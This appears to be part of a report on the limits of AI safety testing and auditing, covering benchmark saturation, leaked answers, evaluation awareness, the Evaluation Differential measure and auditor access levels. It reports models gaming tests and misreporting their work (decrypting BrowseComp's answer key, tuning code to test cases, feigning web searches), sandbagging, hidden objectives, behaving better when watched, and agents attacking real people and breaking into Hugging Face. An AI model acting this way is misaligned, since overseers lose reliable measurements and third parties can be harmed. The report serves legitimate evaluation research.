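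A test on random prompts predicts how often a model will fail only if people keep sending similar prompts, and attackers deliberately send different ones. Imagine that a model is safe except when a request contains one odd phrase, which appears in one in a million ordinary prompts. A test with 1,000 random prompts has a 0.1% chance of including it. Then someone posts the phrase online, and it spreads to one prompt in a thousand. The model hasn't changed, but failures rise from one per million uses to 1,000 per million.

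*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that partly avoids the need for millions of trials. It gives each test query a continuous risk score, even if no failure occurs, and uses the pattern of scores to estimate how risky the worst queries would be in a far larger set. Hydrologists similarly estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Like counting failures, the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. A developer could apply it fairly well to ordinary mistakes after release, using logs of real queries, but it would be much less reliable against people searching for a weakness.

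### Later models and autonomous behaviour

Developers also use tests to predict what their next models will do. The usual method, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, is to look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. If the precursor is absent, the developer assumes it can safely continue for a while. This works only if a precursor exists and appears early enough for the developer to test for it before the dangerous ability emerges.

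Recent results suggest that the gap can be short. On ARC Prize's official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% by July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Puzzle games aren't dangerous, but a developer that took a low score in July to mean it had plenty of time would have had about two months. Better elicitation would have given some warning, since the two memory settings had already nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games.

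A result can become outdated between two versions of the same model. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both ranges.

Barnett and Thiergart are most pessimistic about testing for autonomous behaviour. With misuse, testers only have to keep ahead of human attackers, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human has found. Testers can look for harmful tendencies with a "honeypot", a situation in which the model could do harm and seem to get away with it. If the model does harm, they have proved that it has the tendency, but they learn less if it doesn't, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

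Barnett and Thiergart also say that there aren't even theoretical approaches to measuring such tendencies. That claim is too strong when it comes to comparing models. A fall from 48% to 0% on the same test of overstepping is too large to be chance unless there were very few trials, and it is useful to know that one model oversteps less than another in the same situations. But testers lack a basis for extending the result to different situations or to the next model. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, that "mission creep" was common. This is one writer's impression of a later version, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's 0% result, but users of that version couldn't have relied on that result.

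### The engineers' reply

Engineers avoid having to crash 30 million cars before selling one by running a modest number of tests and inferring the rest from safety margins and knowledge of how things break. Aircraft makers, for example, show that a wing can bear one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service. They don't have to test every lighter load, because a wing that survives the heavy one will survive those too. They also know how metal fatigues, so they can simulate years of flying with a machine that bends a wing repeatedly on the ground.

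In the decision rule above, such knowledge belongs in $O_0$. If engineers have good reason to think that the odds of a dangerous fault are only 1 to 100, and an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a delay, the product meets the threshold before the first trial. If they started from even odds, they would need hundreds or thousands of clean trials. Most of the confidence in a well-understood machine therefore comes from understanding how it works, and testing checks that understanding.

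Margins carry over to AI reasonably well for misuse. Testers can remove the safety training, fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and provide more experts and computing time than any likely attacker has. If the model still can't help to make a weapon, a weaker attacker probably won't get that help from it either. This is evidence of absence. Barnett and Thiergart say without qualification that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, which understates what such tests can show, although they accept the same reasoning for misuse. McFadyen and colleagues plot score against computing budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the testers haven't found the limit. A curve that levels off is more reassuring, but time and step limits can also flatten it.

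The right size for the margin is harder to determine. Steelmakers have tested enough samples to know how much steel's strength varies, so they can choose a safety factor with some confidence. The table of setups shows no comparable regularity. Changing the setup multiplied one score by about 14 and another by 1.4. If a cautious regulator in 2024 had multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score on buffer overflows by ten, the resulting estimate of 50% would still have been 21 points too low.

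A margin that allows for more of one resource may also fail to cover changes in another. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted memory, it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort switched off. Testers who saw only the standard results might have thought 62.7% was near the model's limit.

The wing test also depends on loads being ordered from light to heavy, but requests to a model have no such order. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may refuse a blunt request for something dangerous but comply with the same request in the past tense. A tester who has tried the hardest case therefore still has to try the easier ones.

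The largest gap is in developers' knowledge of how their models work. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that developers don't design a model's abilities one by one, and have to test it to find out what it can do. They can't yet calculate from its weights which requests will make it fail, the way an engineer can calculate where a beam will bend. They do understand some of the parts around the model. For example, if a developer gives a model no connection to the internet, the case that it can't attack outside computers rests partly on ordinary network security, which engineers can inspect directly.

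## How a known test loses its value: saturation, leaked answers and models that recognise tests

A test that works well today may be of little use in three years, and a test written into a statute has to stay useful for at least that long. Gebru and colleagues' third premise was that such a test becomes the target and no one does more than it requires. How much companies do beyond the test is up to them. Whether a test stays useful once people know about it is partly a technical question, and there is now a good deal of evidence on it.

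A school exam can lose its value in four ways, each with an equivalent in AI testing. Pupils may get so good that nearly all of them score full marks (saturation). Someone may put the answers online (contamination). Teachers may drill the class on last year's questions and neglect the rest of the subject (optimising for the score). The class may behave well only because it has noticed an inspector at the back of the room (evaluation awareness). Writing new questions helps with the first three problems but not the fourth.

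### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the benchmark's Tier 4 section in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later, in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act two years after the Commission proposed it, so a benchmark chosen at the start could have become saturated before the law was finished.

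Saturation is at least easy to spot from the scores. It is a particular problem for tests of precursors, the easier abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. Once models pass such a test, it no longer gives reassurance about the dangerous ability, and someone has to write a harder test.

Safety tests can saturate too. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, the best possible result, on OpenAI's test of overstepping permissions. The test can't show any improvement beyond that, though it could still reveal if a later model does worse.

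### Leaked answers

Benchmark answers reach the public web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, as *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) explains in a passage reproduced from Anthropic. A developer that collects web pages for training can pick up the answers unintentionally, and a model allowed to search the web may come across them during the test.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate if the model gets every leaked question right. Let $c$ be the share of questions that have leaked and $a$ the model's accuracy on the others:

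$$\text{score}=c+(1-c)\,a$$

A model that can answer 60% of the questions without having seen them scores 68% if a fifth of them have leaked, and 80% if half have. Testers rarely know the leaked share $c$, but they can estimate how much it raised the score by writing new questions of similar difficulty and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets.

Leaked answers to a test of dangerous knowledge make a model look more capable than it is, so a regulator that relies on the score will be too cautious. Leaks are a bigger worry for a test of safe behaviour, because the model may have learned the approved answers and will look safer than it is.

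### Optimising for the score

A developer can raise a model's score without seeing the answers, by training it on questions in the same style and keeping whichever version scores best. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The score goes up, but the ability or behaviour it was supposed to measure improves less, or not at all.

Models can do something similar in the middle of a task. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known flaws in its scoring. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside the function that the test measured, and tuned its program to the test's specific cases.

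Aiming at a score does little harm if the easiest way to raise it is to fix the problem. After a series of incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into tests. The company found that improving the score on these tests also made the model safer in real use. OpenAI was judging its own repair, but the result is plausible because the tests copied situations in which the model had gone wrong.

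OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) warns that developers who keep turning the misbehaviour they catch into tests, and then improving their models' results on those tests, may select for models that misbehave only where nobody is monitoring them.

A test can lose its value even when no law requires its use, as FrontierMath did. But a law that requires a test gives developers a stronger reason to optimise for the score, and it may oblige them to keep using the test after it has lost its value.

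### The BrowseComp case

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had twice found the answers by working out that it was taking this test. The model started with ordinary searches, then suspected a test because the question was oddly specific and had more conditions than a real user would probably set. It identified the benchmark and searched for the answers.

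The benchmark's makers had encrypted the answers, but the key was in public code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program to decrypt them. The model's web tool couldn't process the file, so the model found another copy and decrypted the whole set. *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports that one of the two attempts used 40.5 million tokens.

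When several agents worked together, they reached 11 answers in ways the test's makers hadn't intended, nine of them by coming across leaked material. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The overall score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

The case is more worrying for anyone who hopes to protect a test by hiding the answers, because encryption had kept them from leaking by accident but didn't stop a model that searched for the key. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, point out that the model got round the test with the same ability the test was meant to measure. Models that are better at web research will therefore probably be better at getting round such tests.

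### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or only internal, that someone is probably testing it. Researchers can ask the model about it, read the model's written reasoning, or look for signs in its internal activations. These methods give very different figures.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used the first two methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They gave transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had software check the original model's reasoning for mentions of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends.

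| Where the transcript came from | Copy identified it as a test | Model mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% |
| OpenAI's private coding test | 99.51% | 0% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that an earlier study found models guess "test" too often. But GPT-5.2 flagged only about one real conversation in 20 as a test, and some of those came from users informally trying out the model, so it wasn't simply calling everything a test. The figures in the middle column show only that the model can recognise a test when asked, and it may not consider the possibility otherwise.

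A model's internal activations suggest that it recognises some tests without mentioning them. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the public coding tasks, and in 16% of a test for destructive behaviour while coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to take part.

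In some tests, newer models much more often consider the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model did not necessarily conclude that it was being tested, but a tester can hardly assume that it took the scenarios for real life.

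Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months. This awareness can grow even when developers don't train for it. OpenAI studied metagaming (reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored) in its o3 model during training meant only to improve its capabilities. On alignment tests that were not part of this training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

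Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The drop could mean that it recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised them without writing that down.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments show that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained models not to break rules covertly. The models then broke rules less often, but they also showed more awareness of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about tests and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. So at least part of the improvement depended on the models' belief that someone was testing them.

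A single line telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In an experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut 34% of the time. When an added line described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial situation, and peralice calls it very tentative.

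OpenAI's own comparison of tests with real use suggests the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents based on six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a great deal.

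SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when researchers told it that a test was about respecting warnings, but only 18% of the time when they told it that the same test was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material that a model reads). It may have treated genuine warnings as part of an attack. A model that recognises a test but guesses its purpose wrongly can therefore get a worse score than it deserves.

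This may also explain why the results differ. The line peralice added mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, so it revealed the test to Fable 5.2 and strongly hinted at its purpose.

Models also respond to who is asking. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of this by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues. They made up computer accounts for 280 people, in four groups of 70: well-known figures in AI, invented colleagues of theirs, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude could see each person's name, email address and occupation. It then did four tasks unrelated to the person's identity, such as grading an answer or estimating its chance of solving a hard problem.

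With the well-known AI figures, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary people, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of ten. These average differences are small but too consistent to be chance, and a few individuals had a larger effect. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues then tried her name on 24 models from several companies, and 22 became less confident.

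The study compared users with one another, not tests with real use, so it can't show how much safety scores are off. But it suggests that scores could be wrong because many tests use invented people and companies, which a model may treat differently from real ones. The models also rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that this used to be visible in some models' reasoning but no longer is in newer ones.

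### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a measure for the gap between tests and real use. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some behaviour in test-like settings, and $P_D$ its rate on the same tasks in settings like ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is

$$\text{ED}=P_T-P_D.$$

The formula doesn't mention awareness. A gap counts whatever its cause, so an auditor can measure it without first settling what the model knows.

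An averaged score can't reveal this gap. Suppose Model A behaves safely in every test-like setting and never in an ordinary one, while Model B behaves safely half the time in both. On an equal mix of the two kinds of setting, each model averages 50%, but ED is 1 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Running more tests on the same mix would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't show the gap.

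Most real benchmarks are worse than this because they contain no ordinary settings. On a purely test-like benchmark, Model A would score 100% even though it never behaves safely in use, while Model B would score 50%.

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they had tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the change, a question that can't be settled from test scores alone.

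Vishwarupe and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show what a gap can do to a safety claim. A developer finds that its model schemes in 5% of test cases, and claims that the rate in use is no more than 10%. Suppose other evidence puts ED at −0.20, because the model holds back during tests. Then

$$P_D=P_T-\text{ED}=0.05-(-0.20)=0.25.$$

The model would scheme in 25% of cases in use, two and a half times the 10% limit, even though it passed the test with a rate of 5%. The claim would be false if the rate were more than five percentage points higher in use than in the test.

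The figure of −0.20 is invented, and nobody has published a measured ED for scheming. The experiments by OpenAI and Apollo come closest, but they compared tests in which the models reasoned about being tested with tests in which they didn't, and neither condition was ordinary use.

If the behaviour is a good one, such as respecting a warning, a negative ED means that the model does it more often in use than in tests. Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in this direction for all six models. A regulator that relied on those test scores would be more likely to block a safe model than to approve an unsafe one.

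### Which claims survive

A claim that a model can do something holds even if the model behaves differently in tests and in use, because a success proves the ability under the test's conditions, whether or not the model recognised the test. A claim about how often something happens in use is weaker. If an auditor knows only that a model shows the behaviour less often in tests, the 5% becomes a minimum for the rate in use. The weakest claim is that a rate stays below a limit, which a law with a pass mark relies on, because it may be false even though the model passed.

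An incident in July 2026 gives good reason to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model thought nobody would get hurt. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

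Evaluation awareness therefore mostly makes good results less reliable. A bad result is still worth acting on, although Hsu and Arnesen's findings suggest that the problem may be less common than the result indicates.

### Fresh and secret tests

New questions make leaked answers useless, and harder ones reverse saturation. If the questions are also secret, developers can't easily train models to answer them. But changing the questions each year makes scores harder to compare over time, so regulators lose some of the comparability that makes a standard test attractive. Exam boards deal with this by repeating a few old questions in each new paper, although every repeat is another chance for a leak. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the test, such as the scoring errors that Li and colleagues discovered in their own work.

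None of this does much to stop models recognising tests. Williams and colleagues included two of OpenAI's private tests, and the copy of GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% and 99.5% of the transcripts as tests. It didn't need to know the questions beforehand, because tests tend to have a recognisable style.

Making artificial scenarios more lifelike helps somewhat. According to Longterm Wiki, a realism filter in Anthropic's automated testing tool, Petri 2.0, reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3%. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the contest to continue, since developers can train models against any clue or detection method that testers publish. They therefore favour keeping some probes unpublished and changing methods regularly over relying on a fixed protocol.

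### Data from real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Williams and colleagues developed a way to do something similar before a model is released. They took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off just after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and software checked the replies for misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 identified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.38% for real ones.

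They used the method to forecast how often models would misbehave after release. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed.

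Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show a fault introduced with GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls it calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce.

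Steinhardt has a more basic objection to relying on samples of real use. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he told Krywko. Replaying old conversations through a new model partly answers him, because the new model gives new replies to the old requests. After GPT-5.1 was released, Williams and colleagues found that their method would have exposed calculator hacking before the release, but they showed this for only one fairly common fault. Old conversations don't include the uses that people will think of once a model can do more, and few involve someone trying to build a weapon. Artificial tests are still necessary for both cases, even if the model recognises them.

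The forecasts also depend on access to real conversations. They left out business customers and everyone who reached the model through the API, so they don't cover most products that other companies build on it. Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data, but they are still accurate enough for a rough independent check.

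### Building a setting that the model takes for real use

To measure ED, an auditor needs a second setting that the model doesn't also treat as a test. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it recognises a test and in 25% when it doesn't. An auditor builds a setting that is supposed to resemble ordinary use, but the model recognises it nine times out of ten. The auditor will then see misbehaviour in

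$$0.9\times5\%+0.1\times25\%=7\%$$

of cases. The measured ED is −0.02 instead of −0.20, and the model appears to be safely under a 10% limit.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest checking whether people can tell the test setting from ordinary use without being told which is which, though a model may notice clues that people miss. They also suggest trying several versions of ordinary use in case one is unrepresentative. Some tasks, such as competition problems, hardly exist outside tests, so there is no ordinary version to compare. In those cases they want the auditor to report that ED is unknown. They warn against letting the developer alone decide what counts as ordinary use, since it could choose a version that suits its model.

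Agents make this harder because they act on files, websites and other software. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate those systems' responses. At first, an AI judge picked the imitation as real in only 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original records, a copy of the code and other help.

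A later model may recognise a test setting that earlier models did not. According to SEIKOURI, OpenAI said in December 2026 that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness. An auditor would therefore have to repeat these checks for every new model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to stop it recognising tests. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, which had grown during training. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the experiment. Misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

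The original 0% was therefore probably due in part to the model's suspicion. It is hard to know how much, because suppressing a feature can have side effects. A model that is worse at detecting fake content might also be worse at detecting harmful requests, and would then misbehave more for reasons unrelated to tests.

Reading internal signals without changing them avoids that problem but shows less. The 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified means that the model represented those problems as tests, but it might have written the same code if it had not represented them that way. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore treat the effect on that benchmark as unknown until someone runs the same tasks in a more ordinary setting.

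Training can also easily make these signals unreliable. OpenAI warns that training a model against its written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internals, may only teach it to avoid detection. In one test where o3 had the opportunity to falsify records, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% between a late stage of its capabilities training and its release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down what it was considering. A regulator that set a pass mark for such a signal would give developers a reason to train models against it.

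## What an auditor can find: access, data, computing power and time

An outside auditor can't read a model's internal signals or replay its users' conversations unless the developer agrees, and developers usually offer much less access. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to it for about a week before release (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Auditors can miss a fault because they see too little of the model, ask too few questions, lack the computing power to analyse the answers or run out of time. The fault may also lie outside what they were asked to examine.

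### Auditing a model, a company or compliance with a rule

Suppose a developer says that its chatbot won't help anyone make a weapon. Someone auditing the model would try to get that help, and could conclude that a particular version did or didn't give it under the test conditions. Someone auditing the company's safety process would find out who ran the tests, what they did about failures and whether anyone had the power to delay the release. That auditor might conclude that the company follows its own procedures, but it could still release a dangerous model while following them.

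A compliance auditor compares a company's conduct with a law or standard, so the audit's conclusion can be no better than that rule. If a law requires only that developers publish their test results, a developer complies by publishing them, even if the results are alarming.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of the most advanced developers to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use. They warn that testing one component can give a false picture of the whole. An incident six months later supports this. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so an audit of its public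 products wouldn't have covered it.

### From outputs to internals, records and staff

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) set out the usual terms for types of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and lets the auditor fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as its code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

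Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see only the outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every input, so the auditor has to guess which ones might cause trouble. White-box access lets software use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor may not know whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

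The blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, disagreed in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). On this view, the auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is a job for engineers. The blogger works from all the available records of how a system treated real people, so there is no need to guess at inputs. This works for a credit-scoring system, but a general-purpose model has no such records before its release, and a rare disaster may not appear in them afterwards.

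Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when auditors need more. One advantage they claim is that the system's answers are sure to reflect how it would behave in practice, but that now looks too optimistic for models that can detect a test.

Charnock and colleagues add information and time to the description of access, and propose three levels:

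| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs only | Basic, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as test methods and sample sizes | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | All internals | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and red-team transcripts | A release that depends on the audit's result |

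Black-box access, in which an auditor sees only a model's outputs, can still be broad. Charnock and colleagues include access to the model's raw reasoning or to a version without safety training. They class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Because the labels are ambiguous, an audit report needs to state exactly what the auditor could do.

The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. A longer audit takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model so much during the audit that the results no longer apply to the released version.

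Deeper access also creates security risks. For example, outsiders can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns. Developers can reduce the risk by letting auditors run analyses on the developer's servers without copying the model, or by having them work on site.

### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers need a model whose faults they already know to find out which kinds of access help. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with four human teams. The model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. For instance, if it believed that reward models gave higher scores to answers with film recommendations, it would add one whether or not the user wanted it. Training had also taught it to conceal this objective.

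A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team that had only API access didn't. But with so few teams, the difference could be due to skill or luck as well as access. The same people can't repeat the audit, because they already know the answer.

AI agents can start each attempt afresh. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The key methods were searching the training data and reading the model's internals. These rates may somewhat overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

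Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Simple black-box methods failed on it. The researchers found a feature inside the model that became active when the model exploited the biases, but they don't know whether this feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

In a larger experiment, by contrast, the best tool worked without access to the model's internals. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models. An AI investigator had ten guesses at each model's behaviour, and the researchers repeated every investigation 16 times. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied pieces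 of text for the audited model to continue.

Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse. On the models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which altered activations to push the models towards honesty, lowered the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. The AuditBench investigator couldn't search the training data, a key method in the earlier game. It also ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had given it. Deeper access helps little if the auditor can't interpret what it reveals. And the best black-box tool still needed the developer's cooperation, because an ordinary chat window doesn't let users remove the chat format and have the model continue raw text.

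An audit's result also depends on how well the fault is hidden. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that openly sabotaged their developer and correctly cleared two harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers had to decide which of five models were concealing abilities. They classified one of the five correctly after 160 person-hours, and two of the five after another 80.

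### Trading access for data or computing power

These games mostly vary the auditor's access or tools. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources together. They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. Access meant how much of the audited model was available to the probe, starting with the output and working back through the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation). Data meant the number of queries or conversations, and computing power meant the size of the probe.

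The fairness audit estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

$$\Delta=\left|\text{average for group A}-\text{average for group B}\right|$$

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. Depending on the other resources, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

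Simple statistics explains much of this. If an auditor divides $n$ random queries equally between two groups and compares the shares of yes answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most $1/\sqrt n$. That bound is 0.5 with four queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. The outputs contain the information the auditor needs, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

Access mattered most for detecting manipulated answers. An auditor might send a lender's system the file of an applicant the system would reject, and the lender might return the system's answer for a similar applicant it would accept. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

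With only yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had, because an acceptance looks the same whichever file produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the hidden layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the file that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

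For the third task, detecting lies, they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model's instructions told it to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and reply but not those instructions. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, its average scores were:

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
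|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations.

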